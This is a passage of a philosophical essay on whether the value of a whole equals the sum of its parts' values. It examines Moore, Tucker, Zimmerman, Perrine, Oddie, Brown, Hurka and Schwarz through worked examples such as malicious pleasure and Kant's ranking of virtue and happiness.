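Many conditional theorists can accept additivism if they add the values that parts have in context. Fletcher illustrates this with A, who takes pleasure in believing that B admires him. Moore kept the pleasure at +5 throughout and gave the combinations values of their own. In the table below, the totals and the values of B's attitudes are Fletcher's, and the values of the pleasure are those that make each sum equal its total.

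| B's real attitude to A | Value of B's attitude | Value of A's pleasure there | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | +5 | +15 | +20 |
| Indifference | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Loathing | −5 | −5 | −10 |

Chris Tucker's *A Holist Balance Scale* (2022) develops a similar procedure for reasons. It models them as weights on a scale, with the reasons for an action in one pan and the reasons against it in the other. Dancy had criticised this model because a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is on the scale, whereas one consideration can change the weight of another. Tucker replies that physical weight depends on context too. A phone weighs less in space than on Earth, but the weights of the things on a scale still add up wherever the scale is.

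Each consideration in his model has a default weight, which is its weight apart from any particular context. Enablers and disablers determine whether it has any weight in a given situation. Amplifiers (Dancy's intensifiers) and attenuators then raise or lower that weight. The result is the consideration's embedded weight, and the model adds the embedded weights together.

Tucker's main example is a choice between saving his wife and saving two strangers. If everyone's wellbeing counts equally, he has twice as much reason to save the strangers, but it seems permissible to save his wife. One explanation is that the marriage is a further reason to save her, added to the reason her wellbeing gives him. He would then have two aims, to save her and to save the marriage. Tucker finds this comically awkward, because he would be thinking that he should save the strangers if he stood to lose only his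 wife and not the marriage. He prefers to say that the marriage amplifies the reason her wellbeing gives him, making it at least as strong as the reasons to save the two strangers combined.

The rejected explanation resembles Moore's treatment of wholes, because it leaves the original item unchanged and adds another. Tucker prefers the amplifier because a loving husband would care about his wife, so the preference isn't just about how to count reasons. But the example concerns how strong a reason one person has, and a stranger to the couple needn't think that the wife's survival makes the world better than the survival of two other people. Using the example as evidence about value therefore requires Dancy's link between values and reasons.

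Tucker also restricts which reasons may be weighed. Suppose that heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but that running in both is less miserable than running in either alone. The weights of the two reasons can't simply be added, because heat and rain matter only through the misery they cause, so Tucker counts the misery instead. Tucker also rules out counting both the fact that an action causes pain and the fact that it causes severe pain, because the two overlap. Adding the weights of the top 60% and the bottom 60% of a phone would likewise count the middle 20% twice.

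In a harder case, benefiting either Bert or Ernie, when only he can benefit, provides 10 units of reason, but benefiting both provides only 18. Their benefits don't overlap, so addition seems to fail. Tucker replies that each benefit weakens the other from 10 to 9, and 9 + 9 = 18.

This rescue is almost too easy, because some set of adjusted weights will produce any total, just as Moore could always reach the right total by adding some amount for the whole. Tucker guards against this by requiring an explanation for every departure from a default, and by requiring a consideration to have the same weight wherever the same conditions and modifiers are present. If a second benefit lowers Bert's from 10 to 9 here, it must do the same in any other case that is alike in every relevant respect. These requirements rule out adjusting each case as one pleases, but many assignments of weights can still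 satisfy them.

Dalia Drai had argued that a model of this kind offers no principled way to assign the defaults. Tucker proposes to infer them from judgements about which actions are permissible, as scientists infer quantities they can't observe from ones they can. The judgement about his wife implies that the marriage at least doubles the weight of the reason to save her, but the multiplier could be 2 or 20. Narrowing the range would require further cases, such as a choice between his wife and five strangers.

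### Why the pleasure and not the pain?

If values change with context, why does John's pleasure turn bad instead of Mary's pain becoming worse? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this question to Campbell Brown. Suppose that her pain would be worth −10 if nobody gloated, his pleasure would be worth +5 with an innocent object, and the whole situation is worth −20. The total is −20 if the pleasure falls to −10 and the pain stays the same, but also if the pleasure stays at +5 and the pain falls to −25. The question doesn't arise for Moore because he attributes the extra badness to the combination.

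In malicious pleasure, the part that changes value seems to be the pleasure. John may be wrong that Mary is in pain, in which case no pain exists that could have become worse. His gloating is still bad, so the badness must belong to something on his side, and the pleasure is the obvious candidate. It would be strange if the badness moved to Mary's pain when his belief turned out to be true. Moore holds that the pleasure is as good as ever, so he has to explain why people blame it.

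In other wholes, it is less clear which part becomes more valuable on the conditional view. In Moore's example of seeing a beautiful painting, it could be either the painting or the consciousness of it. Hurka suggests that it is the painting's beauty, because admiring something with no intrinsic goodness seems to involve a kind of mistake. Noah Lemos replies that one can admire a skilful tennis shot or a well-cut suit without thinking that either is intrinsically good. Lemos seems right, and without Hurka's argument there is little reason to choose the painting over the consciousness of it.

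In a 2002 article, Bradley also argued that certain organic unities cause trouble for the conditional view. Variety seems to cause it serious trouble. Suppose a painting and a piece of music are worth 10 each, and having both is worth 24 because they are so different. A conditional theorist could raise each to 12, much as Tucker lowers Bert's and Ernie's benefits equally. That seems reasonable when the parts start out equal. But if the painting is worth 10, the music 6 and the pair 20, nothing about the painting or the music seems to settle whether the extra 4 units should be split equally or in proportion to the original values. The extra value comes from the contrast between them, so it is more natural to assign it to the pair, as Moore would.

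Lemos's general objection is that conditional theorists can only decide arbitrarily which parts change in value, and by how much. He thinks Mooreans avoid this problem because they needn't treat the value of a whole as a sum. That is true of Lemos's own version of the view, but Moore's formula is a sum, and nothing in it explains why the extra amount for John's gloating should be −15 rather than −12. So Moore can't justify the amounts any better than conditional theorists can.

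The charge about *which part* changes in value succeeds against some applications of the conditional view. When one part is a response to something, as John's pleasure is a response to Mary's pain, a conditional theorist has independent grounds for saying that the response changes in value. The theorist can appeal to cases where the response's object doesn't exist, or to what a decent person would object to. Those grounds are missing when the parts are merely side by side, as the painting and the music are. A philosopher could accept the conditional view of malice and Moore's view of variety, but would then have to give up the claim that context always works by changing the values of the parts.

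## Zimmerman's view: some parts have no value to keep

Zimmerman thinks John's gloating over Mary's pain is bad, but that John's being pleased, considered apart from what he is pleased about, is evaluatively inadequate. This means that it is not good, bad or neutral. Moore and the conditional theorists disagree about what value John's pleasure has while he gloats, but they agree that it has one. Chisholm supposed that the whole defeats a good part. On Zimmerman's view, there is no good part to defeat, and no value that could change with its surroundings.

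Zimmerman thinks some states are described in too little detail to have a value. Having no value is different from having a value of zero, just as a painting that isn't for sale has no price, while a free newspaper has a price of zero. He observes that almost everyone has assumed that if states can have value at all, then every state has some value, even if only a neutral one.

### States inside states

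Adapting an idea from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, Zimmerman takes a state to be a thing's having a property at a time. On this account, John is pleased in virtue of being pleased at Mary's pain, so Zimmerman counts the less specific state, John's being pleased, as part of the more specific one.

Suppose we apply the intentional version of the isolation test to "John is pleased". Calling this state bad would mean considering Mary's pain again, and nothing in the description suggests that the state is neutral. Good is the more tempting answer, and the one Chisholm and Lemos give. In his 2001 book *The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, Zimmerman warned against confusing John's being pleased with his being *just* pleased, which means pleased in a way that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate, and neither deserved nor undeserved. Being just pleased may well be good, but it is not part of John's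 gloating, because the pleasure in gloating is inappropriate.

This explains well how Moore's isolation test could mislead. Someone who imagines a pleasure existing alone imagines it without a bad object, and the goodness of that pleasure is no evidence about the value of the bare state that gloating shares with innocent enjoyment. Lemos objects that Zimmerman breaks his own rule, since he reaches his verdict by thinking about innocent and malicious versions of the state instead of the state itself. Zimmerman replies that he mentions those versions only to make sure we have the right description in mind. That seems fair, but as he admits, it doesn't establish that the bare state has no value.

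### Counting the same badness twice

If less specific states are parts of more specific ones, adding up the values of parts quickly gives the wrong total. Zimmerman values John's gloating at −10, for example, and then adds irrelevant details to it.

| State | Value | Zimmerman's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| John is pleased | none | Inadequate |
| John is pleased at Mary's pain | −10 | Basic |
| John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting | −10 | Not basic |
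| John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and smoking a cigar | −10 | Not basic |

The sitting and the cigar don't affect the value, so the last state is worth −10, like the two before it. But those two states are both parts of it, and their values add up to −20 because the sum counts the same gloating twice.

The usual remedy is to add up only *basic* values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gilbert Harman with pointing out the need for such a notion in 1967, though Harman gave no precise account of it. Zimmerman defines it using inadequacy: a state has basic value if it has value and none of its proper parts does (a proper part is any part other than the whole itself). John's being pleased at Mary's pain qualifies, because his merely being pleased has no value. The versions with the sitting and the cigar don't qualify, because each contains a state that is already worth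 −10. The value of a whole is then

$$V(\text{whole}) = \text{the sum of the basic values it contains}$$

where a state with basic value counts as containing itself. The version with the cigar contains one basic value, so its total is −10, as it should be.

The definition needs an exception for time. Without one, no stretch of gloating would have basic value, because an hour of gloating has half an hour of gloating as a part, and the half-hour is presumably bad too. In 2001, Zimmerman exempted parts that are just shorter stretches of the same state.

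The concept of inadequacy is also useful in cases that don't involve malice. Suppose John's being pleased to a certain degree is worth 10 and Jane's being displeased to a certain degree is worth −20. Both together are worth −10, but no sum gives the value of the state in which *either* John is pleased *or* Jane is displeased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, on Zimmerman's view, such either-or states have no value, and neither do negative states such as John's not being pleased.

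Even a simple hedonist, who calculates a pleasure's value by multiplying its duration by its intensity, can use the idea. On this theory, "John is pleased" is inadequate because it gives neither number. A state that gives both has basic value, and the further detail that John is pleased at Mary's pain is irrelevant. A hedonist who thinks the objects of pleasures matter would say instead that only the state that includes Mary's pain as the object has basic value, and that this state is bad.

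Zimmerman counts this flexibility as an advantage, since any theory of value can use his definition. But the flexibility also makes additivism very easy to satisfy. The sum for a state with basic value contains only that state's own value, so it is always correct. Anyone can make the sum work for an apparent organic unity by declaring that its parts have no value. At the extreme Zimmerman mentions, only the entire world has value and everything smaller is inadequate. Additivism would then be true, but nobody could use it to calculate a whole's value from its parts. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that the thesis matters only if wholes and parts can exist independently, which John's bare state of being pleased cannot do. Zimmerman needs evidence that this state lacks value, other than the fact that the sum then works.

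### Nothing to welcome

Zimmerman argues from the principle that if something is good, it is fitting for anyone who considers it to favour it for its own sake. Chisholm and Lemos also accept this principle. It implies that if John's being pleased is good even while he gloats, we should welcome it, but Zimmerman finds nothing there to welcome. He thinks we should withhold any attitude toward the bare state, including disfavour and indifference, until we know more, since it could equally be part of an innocent pleasure.

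A defender of Chisholm can reply that defeat is already familiar from reasons for belief. If a ball looks red to you, you have a reason to believe that it is red. If you then learn that an eye disorder makes green things look red to you, the reason seems to disappear without being outweighed. Zimmerman agrees, but he says that the ball's appearance *would otherwise* have given you a reason. He likewise accepts that a pleasure would have been good in other circumstances, but he finds it odd to claim that it is good now, while John is gloating. This is a fair complaint against Moore, but a conditional theorist already accepts it and thinks the pleasure is now bad.

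Lemos answers Zimmerman by comparing two states, that John is pleased and that Jane is in pain, with nothing said about why. Surely we should prefer the first for its own sake. But if both states are inadequate, neither calls for any attitude, so it is hard to see why we should prefer either.

Zimmerman replies that neither state can occur without some more specific state that does have value. On the simple hedonist theory, the specific state behind John's being pleased will be good and the one behind Jane's being in pain will be bad. So we should prefer John's being pleased for the sake of the specific states, not for its own sake. In 2015, Lemos insisted that we must consider the two bare states alone, and that they still call for a preference. He also rejected the suggestion that this is like preferring an unknown prospect to one that is obviously bad. On Zimmerman's view, John's being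 pleased has no value, which is different from having a value we don't know.

Zimmerman's reply depends on hedonism more than it should. If gloating is bad and compassion is good, Jane's specific state could be better than John's, since he might be gloating and she might be suffering out of compassion. We would probably still prefer John's being pleased, because most pleasures are innocent and most pain has nothing good about it. But that is a guess about the missing details, which gives Zimmerman another way to explain the preference. Lemos can insist that he isn't guessing, but it is hard for anyone to be sure they have ignored the likely details. I don't think this pair of states settles the matter. Both returned to it in 2019. Lemos defended organic unities in *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil*, and Zimmerman argued in *Organic Unities and the Problem of Evil* that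 the defence may not defeat the objection from inadequacy.

### When every version is good

Lemos's objection is stronger when the missing details couldn't change the verdict. Perrine (2018), in *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, considers Carla, who courageously defends an innocent person. In doing so, she also performs a virtuous act, which is a less specific state and so part of the first. If the first state has basic value, then on Zimmerman's definition the less specific one can't have any value. But it seems fitting to be glad that Carla performed a virtuous act, even without knowing which. Perrine also takes from Lemos the case of Anita, who maliciously inflicts great pain on Joseph and so performs a vicious act. It would be strange to have no preference between Carla's performing a virtuous act and Anita's performing a vicious one.

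No further detail could make us regret the virtuous act as such, or welcome the vicious one. Zimmerman withholds an attitude toward John's being pleased because it might belong to something bad, so his reason doesn't apply here. If we accept that the virtuous act has value, his account contradicts itself. It implies that no state with basic value has a part with value, yet Carla's courageous defence has basic value and a part with value.

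Zimmerman argues against giving value to such states. He accepts a version of Moore's rule, on which any two states with exactly the same property have exactly the same value. Suppose Carla's courageous defence is worth 20, and her prudently paying her electric bill at once on another day is worth 2 (the numbers are invented). On both days, the state of Carla performing a virtuous act occurs. If that state took its value from the specific act, it would be worth 20 on one day and 2 on the other, which would break the rule.

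Perrine replies that the less specific state can have an indeterminate value, which we can represent as a range. "Carla performed a virtuous act" would be worth somewhere between 2 and 20 on both days, because the description leaves open which virtuous act she performed. A full range would run from the least valuable kind of virtuous act to the most valuable. The state has the same range whenever it occurs, so Moore's rule still holds.

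This seems right, and it damages Zimmerman's definition of basic value much more than his treatment of gloating. A range for John's being pleased would have to include the values of malicious pleasures as well as innocent ones, so it would run from bad to good. Perrine agrees with Zimmerman that assigning such a value would be absurd. So being pleased can still be inadequate even if performing a virtuous act is not.

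Perrine (2023), in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, proposes a different way to avoid double counting. A state has basic value, roughly, if its description contains the right amount of information for deciding which attitudes are fitting. "George gets a great deal of pleasure from his beer" contains the right amount. "George gets some pleasure from his beer" leaves out how much, which affects how pleased we should be for him. "George gets a great deal of pleasure from his beer on a Tuesday" adds the day, which doesn't affect this. All three states may be good, but only the first goes into the sum. This avoids the contradiction because a state with basic value can have valuable parts, as long as their value isn't basic. However, we must judge which details are relevant before we can add anything up.

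### Compassion

Gloating fits Zimmerman's view because no part of gloating seems worth welcoming. Compassion is harder for his view to handle because it seems to call for two attitudes at once. Suppose Jane suffers when she learns that Mary is in pain. Many philosophers think her compassion is good, and Zimmerman grants this for the sake of argument, although he rejects it. But it also seems right to be sorry that Jane is suffering. It seemed right to be sorry about the pain in deserved punishment too, and that sorrow was the best evidence for Moore's view.

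In 2001, Zimmerman treated compassion, like gloating, as a whole whose parts are all inadequate, but by 2015 he thought this was a mistake. He was prepared to accept that Jane's pain, once we specify its duration and intensity, is bad in itself and worse than her compassion. If the pain is worth −50 and the compassion is worth +10, the difference of 60 needs explaining. Zimmerman suggests that it comes from another part of her compassion, Jane's experiencing an appropriate emotion. If that part is worth +60, the values sum and there is no organic unity.

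On Zimmerman's own account of parts, it isn't clear that this state is part of Jane's compassion. He points out that it is certainly part of a more specific state, Jane's being *appropriately* pained at Mary's pain, but he started from Jane's being pained at Mary's pain. If that original state is good, and it contains her pain but not the appropriate emotion, it is still an organic unity. Zimmerman admits that he has no argument that the values balance, and says only that he knows of no good reason to deny it.

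The new part also creates a problem for his treatment of gloating. If Jane's compassion contains an appropriate emotion that is good, John's gloating should contain an inappropriate emotion that is bad. Then the gloating has a part with value, so it can't have basic value, and the −10 must have another source. Zimmerman must also explain why a definite amount of pain is bad whatever it is about, while a definite amount of pleasure has no value until we know its object. He can say that we are sorry for people who suffer out of compassion but not glad for people who gloat. That is plausible, but it means we are using our attitudes to decide, case by case, which parts are inadequate.

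A part could also have value without adding it to the total. One proposal divides valuable wholes into mere collections and complex unities, which can contain values that don't count toward the larger wholes around them. Jane's pain could then be bad within her compassion without making the world worse. This respects our sorrow for Jane better than calling her pain inadequate would. But the dispute is about the kind of value that makes the world better or worse, and a badness confined to Jane's compassion isn't of that kind. Defenders of the proposal therefore need a second kind of value for the parts, and a rule for when being in a unity keeps that value from counting toward larger wholes.

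## The additive view: with the right parts, values always sum

Zimmerman could keep the claim that values sum because he denied that some parts, such as John's being pleased, have any value to add. Additivists keep it by choosing the parts differently. When the values of the parts don't sum to the value of the whole, they conclude that the whole was divided badly and look for a better division.

### Changing one factor at a time

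Moral philosophers often rely on addition without mentioning it. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) asked whether killing is in itself worse than letting someone die. He imagined two men who each stand to gain if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the child in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but as he comes in, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones does nothing while the child drowns. Jones seems no better than Smith, although Smith kills and Jones only lets die. Rachels concluded that this difference never matters in itself. A doctor who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons would then be in the same moral position as one who withholds treatment for the same reasons.

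Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, rejected the inference from one pair of cases to all the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he traced this inference to the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. On that assumption, if killing always adds −5, Smith's act must be 5 worse than Jones's, and if Smith's act isn't worse, killing adds nothing anywhere. But if the effect of killing depends on the other factors, it could add nothing in the bathroom and a lot elsewhere.

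Other pairs of cases do suggest that killing is worse than letting die. Woollard (2012), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, imagines a rescue worker driving two injured people to hospital. In one case, a boulder is rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside, and the passengers would die if the worker stopped to free him. It seems permissible to drive on. In the other case, the boulder blocks the road, and the only way to reach the hospital is to push it towards Charlie. Pushing it seems wrong, although the same people live and die in both cases.

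In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill considers a similar conflict between Rachels's cases and some of his own, and infers that at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken. This follows only if the difference between killing and letting die has to count in every case or in none. If it can count in some cases and not others, both intuitions could be right.

Warren Quinn's account of the distinction explains how. He thought that killing needs a stronger justification than letting die, which doesn't make every unjustified killing worse than every unjustified letting die. Saving two lives may justify letting the boulder kill Charlie without justifying pushing it at him. Wanting an inheritance justifies neither Smith's killing nor Jones's letting die, so it makes no difference in their case that killing needs the stronger justification. An additivist can accept all this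 and still sum the values of the parts, by counting unjustified harm as a part instead of killing. Additivists can always reply in this way, but it remains to be seen how much this reply helps.

### Virtue, happiness and desert

Brown takes his main example from Graham Oddie, who ascribed to Kant a ranking of four outcomes. Happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown gives the outcomes these values:

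| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

No values for virtue and happiness sum to these totals. Making the virtuous person happy adds 2, while making the vicious person happy subtracts 2, but if the values summed, happiness would make the same difference in both cases. Adding up the table's diagonals is a quick way to check this. If every entry were a row value plus a column value, each diagonal would contain both row values and both column values, so the two diagonals would have the same total, but they total 8 and 4.

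Oddie showed that the ranking becomes additive if we replace happiness with getting what one deserves. A virtuous person gets this by being happy, and a vicious person by being unhappy. (Brown's printed formula has a slip here. It should join "virtuous and happy" with "vicious and unhappy".) If virtue is worth 4, getting what one deserves is worth 2, and their opposites are worth 0, every total comes out right:

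| | Gets what they deserve | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Vicious | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

On this division, happiness matters only because it determines whether people get what they deserve. Kant's ranking is therefore a counterexample only to adding the values of virtue and happiness, not to adding values in general.

Whether the values sum depends on the numbers as well as the parts. If the virtuous and happy outcome were worth 7, the order would be the same, but getting what one deserves would add 3 for a virtuous person and only 2 for a vicious one. Happiness and desert wouldn't sum to the totals either, and there is no other way to describe four outcomes with two independent yes-or-no features. An additivist who cares only about the order can change the 7 back to a 6, but one who thinks the sizes of the differences matter needs another part.

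### Adding without counting twice

Brown's main result doesn't require a part as natural as desert. He treats outcomes as propositions and, like Zimmerman, counts a less specific proposition as part of a more specific one, so "she is happy" is part of "she is virtuous and happy". Brown uses the term "naive additivity" for the additivist's formula without its proviso about overlap, so the value of "X and Y" is always the value of X plus the value of Y.

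This rule leads to absurdity if X and Y are the same proposition. "She is happy and she is happy" means just "she is happy", so the value of her being happy would have to be twice itself. Only zero is twice itself, and the argument works for any proposition, so nothing would be better than anything else.

The mistake is to count the overlap twice. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap too, because both entail the weaker proposition that she is virtuous or happy. Brown corrects the rule by adding to X only what Y contributes beyond it:

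$$v(X \text{ and } Y) = v(X) + v(\text{not-}X \text{ or } Y)$$

Once we know that she is virtuous, learning that she is happy rules out only the possibility that she is virtuous and unhappy. The statement "either she is not virtuous or she is happy" rules out exactly that possibility.

Repeating this division leads to what Brown calls atomic parts, each of which rules out a single complete outcome. A complete outcome settles everything that affects value, here the person's character and happiness. "Virtuous and happy" rules out the other three outcomes, so it has three atomic parts, and its value must be the sum of theirs.

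We can now find the values of the atomic parts from the values of the outcomes. Let T be the total value of all four atomic parts. Each outcome contains every atomic part except the one that rules it out, so the outcome's value is T minus the value of that part. Adding up the values of the four outcomes counts each atomic part three times, so 3T = 6 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 12, and T is 4. The value of ruling out an outcome is therefore 4 minus that outcome's value.

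| Outcome | Value | Value of ruling it out | Sum of the outcome's three atomic parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | −2 | 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 | −2 + 2 + 4 = 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 2 | −2 + 0 + 4 = 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 4 | −2 + 0 + 2 = 0 |

The same steps work for any values and for two or more outcomes, as long as the number is finite. Corrected additivity therefore can't conflict with anyone's judgements about complete outcomes, including the version of Kant's ranking that contains a 7.

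Additivity rules out a little more if we also assume, as some philosophers do, that when a proposition is good, its negation is bad to the same degree. The values of the complete outcomes must then sum to zero, so they can't all be good. Brown replies that we can make them sum to zero by subtracting the average from each value, which turns 6, 4, 2 and 0 into 3, 1, −1 and −3. The order and the differences stay the same, but the best outcome is now three times as good as the second instead of one and a half times. Anyone who thinks such ratios matter can keep additivity and reject the extra assumption.

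The method gives strange values to less specific propositions. Being happy rules out the two unhappy outcomes, so it is worth 0 + 2 = 2. Being unhappy rules out the two happy ones, so it is worth −2 + 4, which is also 2. In the 2022 blog post *On Brown on the composition of value*, Schwarz objects that the method fails even in the simplest case. Suppose all four outcomes are worth 3. Each atomic part is then worth 1, so being happy is worth 2, although every way of being happy is worth 3. Surely a proposition that is equally good however it comes true should have that same value.

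Brown can accept these results because he thinks only the values of complete outcomes matter in practice. Whether you would want it to be true that you either win the lottery or get killed depends on which of the two would happen. Similarly, suppose you could make someone happy without knowing whether she is virtuous. With the values above, doing so gains 2 if she is virtuous and loses 2 if she is vicious, so you should do it if she is more likely to be virtuous. This calculation uses a probability and the values of complete outcomes, but no value for happiness in itself.

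That is a good defence of ignoring the values of the atomic parts. It also means that Brown's additivity doesn't help someone who wants to know what happiness is worth. Brown agrees that additivity is insignificant for propositions.

### When only having both counts

Oddie required more of the parts than Brown does. He described outcomes by at least two factors, such as virtue or vice and happiness or unhappiness, and required them to be independent, meaning that any option from one could occur with any option from another. Virtue and desert meet this condition, but Brown's atomic parts don't. Exactly three of the four hold in every outcome, so one can't change while the others stay fixed.

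This requirement limits what addition can represent. Suppose that having two goods together is worth 1, while having either alone, or neither, is worth 0. One diagonal of the table then totals 1 and the other totals 0. Redividing the outcomes doesn't help, because whichever diagonal contains the outcome worth 1 will still total 1, and the other will total 0. Oddie concluded that no pair of independent factors sums to these values. The same limit applies to a rubric with two criteria that should count only together.

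Brown's atomic parts can handle this case. Ruling out the good outcome is worth −2/3, and ruling out each of the other three is worth 1/3. The good outcome is then worth 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, and each of the others is worth 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 0. Brown thinks Oddie's requirement is arbitrary. For example, a set of five outcomes can never satisfy it, because five is prime and the number of combinations of independent factors is always a product, such as 2 × 2 or 2 × 3.

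That complaint is fair if independence is supposed to be part of what "additive" means, since the idea of a sum doesn't exclude five outcomes. But independence makes the additive view informative, because if the factors can vary separately, we can check whether changing one makes the same difference whatever the others are. Brown's version doesn't allow this check, which is why it passes every test.

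A sum can still support a yes-or-no verdict that requires two goods together. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, discusses someone who wants a plant that needs little water and flowers in summer. Suppose each feature scores +1 when present and −1 when absent, and the person buys a plant only if its total is above zero. A plant with only one of the features scores 0, so the person buys only a plant with both, which scores 2.

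Now suppose that your shopping list has only baked beans and a purple scarf left on it. You should go into a shop that sells just one of them, but such a shop scores 0, so the additive view gets this case right only if a score of 0 is enough to make going in the right choice. Keeling proves that other weights don't help. Whether the rule is "above zero" or "at least zero", it gets one of the two kinds of case wrong. An additivist could switch rules between cases, but then something besides the weights of the reasons would determine what you should do.

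### Enjoying what is worth having

Some theories of well-being hold that two things have value only together. Derek Parfit considered the possibility that pleasure has no value with many kinds of object, and that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty have no value without pleasure. On this proposal, what is good for someone is to engage in these activities while strongly wanting to. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, calls such a theory radical if neither element has any value without the other. If having both is worth 1 and every other case is worth 0, a radical theory assigns exactly the values that Oddie showed no two independent factors can produce. Moderate versions give the elements some value separately and extra value together.

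Hurka argues that these theories misidentify one of the elements. If you eat chocolate while reading a poem that bores you, you have both pleasure and poetry but not the combined good, because the pleasure has to be *in* the poetry. The relevant element is therefore a fitting attitude, one that responds to something worthwhile for its own sake, which Hurka considers a form of virtue.

Once we describe the elements this way, it is much less plausible that they are worthless on their own. Hurka imagines that Tiger Woods plays golf only for the money and would count blades of grass if it paid better. His golf is still excellent, and his life still seems better than if he had earned the same money counting grass. For the other element, Hurka uses Aristotle, whose beliefs about motion were largely false. If Aristotle took pleasure in what he thought was knowledge, his attitude was as fitting as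 if he had really had knowledge, and that attitude seems good too.

Suppose that knowledge without enjoyment is worth 4, enjoying something one only thinks one knows is worth 3, and enjoying real knowledge is worth 7 (the numbers are invented). Someone who has only the knowledge is 3 short of the best case, and the missing enjoyment accounts for the whole shortfall. Hurka doesn't claim to have refuted hybrid theories. There might be a further good in having the two together, but he finds it hard to tell, because the value of the missing element already explains much of the shortfall.

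Adding two independent factors can't produce the values 1, 0, 0 and 0, so Hurka has to persuade us that two of the zeros were wrong. He does this with cases we can judge without assuming additivity, which makes his version of the additive view more convincing than one that keeps the old totals and only rearranges the parts. But a reader who still thinks Woods's golf adds nothing to his life has no reason to accept the sum.

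Hurka also applies the idea to malicious pleasure. If someone gloats over a pain that turns out to be imaginary, the situation is less bad than if the pain were real, but Hurka thinks this is only because there is no pain. Suppose John gloats over Mary's pain, and the pain and the gloating are worth −10 each. On Hurka's view, the two together are worth −20, and the truth of John's belief that Mary is in pain adds nothing. This sum treats John's gloating as a single item, so it doesn't settle whether the pleasure inside the gloating is good, bad or neither.

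### A rule for finding what we value

Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, treats additivity as a rule for working out what we ultimately care about. He likes riding his bike and he likes listening to music, but he doesn't like doing both at once, because he can't focus on either. He takes this to show that focus was missing from the list of things he cares about, not that the values of the two activities don't sum. He treats the Kant example the same way, with desert as the missing item.

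This rule depends on separability. If replacing one component with another improves one complete outcome, the same replacement must improve every other outcome where it is possible. Kant's ranking violates this requirement, because replacing unhappiness with happiness makes the outcome better when the person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. Schwarz infers that we haven't yet found all the components.

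Separability concerns only which outcomes are better, so it doesn't require numbers. This helps answer another of Kagan's questions, why the factors should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication. If happiness always tripled a positive value, we could replace all the values with their logarithms, and tripling would become adding a constant. Schwarz accepts that other operations would work if we changed the scale. But no change of scale helps if one factor sometimes reverses the effect of another, as malice seems to reverse the value of pleasure. In such cases, an additivist has to find different components.

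Schwarz relies on a theorem that separability guarantees an additive scale, given some technical background assumptions. Without those assumptions, separability isn't enough. Suppose that three levels of knowledge and three levels of happiness combine to give these invented values:

| | Low happiness | Medium happiness | High happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Some knowledge | 1 | 4 | 7 |
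| Much knowledge | 5 | 6 | 8 |

More knowledge is better at any level of happiness, and more happiness is better at any level of knowledge, so the values are separable. Yet no set of row and column scores adds up to totals in this order. Little knowledge with medium happiness (2) beats some knowledge with low happiness (1), and some knowledge with high happiness (7) beats much knowledge with medium happiness (6). If this order came from sums, we could add the two comparisons and cancel the scores for "some knowledge" and "medium happiness", which appear on both sides. Little knowledge with high happiness would then have to beat much knowledge with low happiness, but their values in the table are 3 and 5.

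In July 2023, a reader commenting on Schwarz's post questioned restricted solvability. This is the assumption that if changing one component can make an outcome either better or worse than a second outcome, some intermediate version of that component would make the two equally good. The assumption is plausible for happiness alone, which comes in degrees, but less so for a component that combines happiness with desert. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, its value might range from 10 to 20 for the deserving and from 0 to 5 for the undeserving, so no version of the component would be worth 7.

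The reader suggested filling such gaps by adding outcomes to the set, finding an additive scale for the larger set, and then applying that scale to the original outcomes. Schwarz agreed that the assumption might fail but thought the failure might not be serious. An additive scale can exist despite a gap, as it does for the four outcomes in Kant's ranking, where happiness is all or nothing. But because of such gaps, anyone who argues from separability to addition has to defend a claim about which degrees of value are possible.

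### Do the parts explain the total?

Brown anticipates the objection that his method cheats by calculating the values of the parts from the value of the whole, which they are supposed to explain. He replies that he is concerned only with whether the totals match. He thinks the explanatory version of additivity is very implausible, because atomic propositions contain the least information and evaluation should start from more information.

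The reply is enough for his purpose, because philosophers had claimed that views like Kant's contradict additivity, and he shows that they don't. But in making it, he also concedes the charge. Nobody thinks that a virtuous person's happiness is good because it rules out a vicious person's happiness, which is worth 4, and a vicious person's unhappiness, which is worth 2.

Desert is a better candidate because people already believe in it for other reasons. Someone who thinks desert matters will also have opinions about whether a hard worker should earn more than an idle one, and that case played no role in choosing desert to fit Kant's ranking. Schwarz's explanation can be checked in a similar way, since if he cares about focus, he should also dislike phone calls while cycling.

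In some cases the better description is obvious. Keeling imagines a bomb that explodes only if switches in London and Chicago are in opposite positions, and two villains who each plan to flip one of them. We should panic if exactly one villain succeeds, and no weights for their successes add up to that verdict. But an additivist can rightly say that the reason to panic is the explosion.

Schwarz also allows components that are harder to check. Someone who wants to be rich and wants to be famous, but doesn't want to be both, might ultimately care about three things: being rich, being famous and not being both. Adding a component for having both can make the sum correct for any two goods. In the radical theory of well-being, for example, each element would be worth 0 and having both would be worth 1. Oddie would have excluded the third component because it isn't independent of the other two.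 If additivists allow it without further support, they can fit any total, as Moore could, so a good fit is no evidence that they have found what matters.

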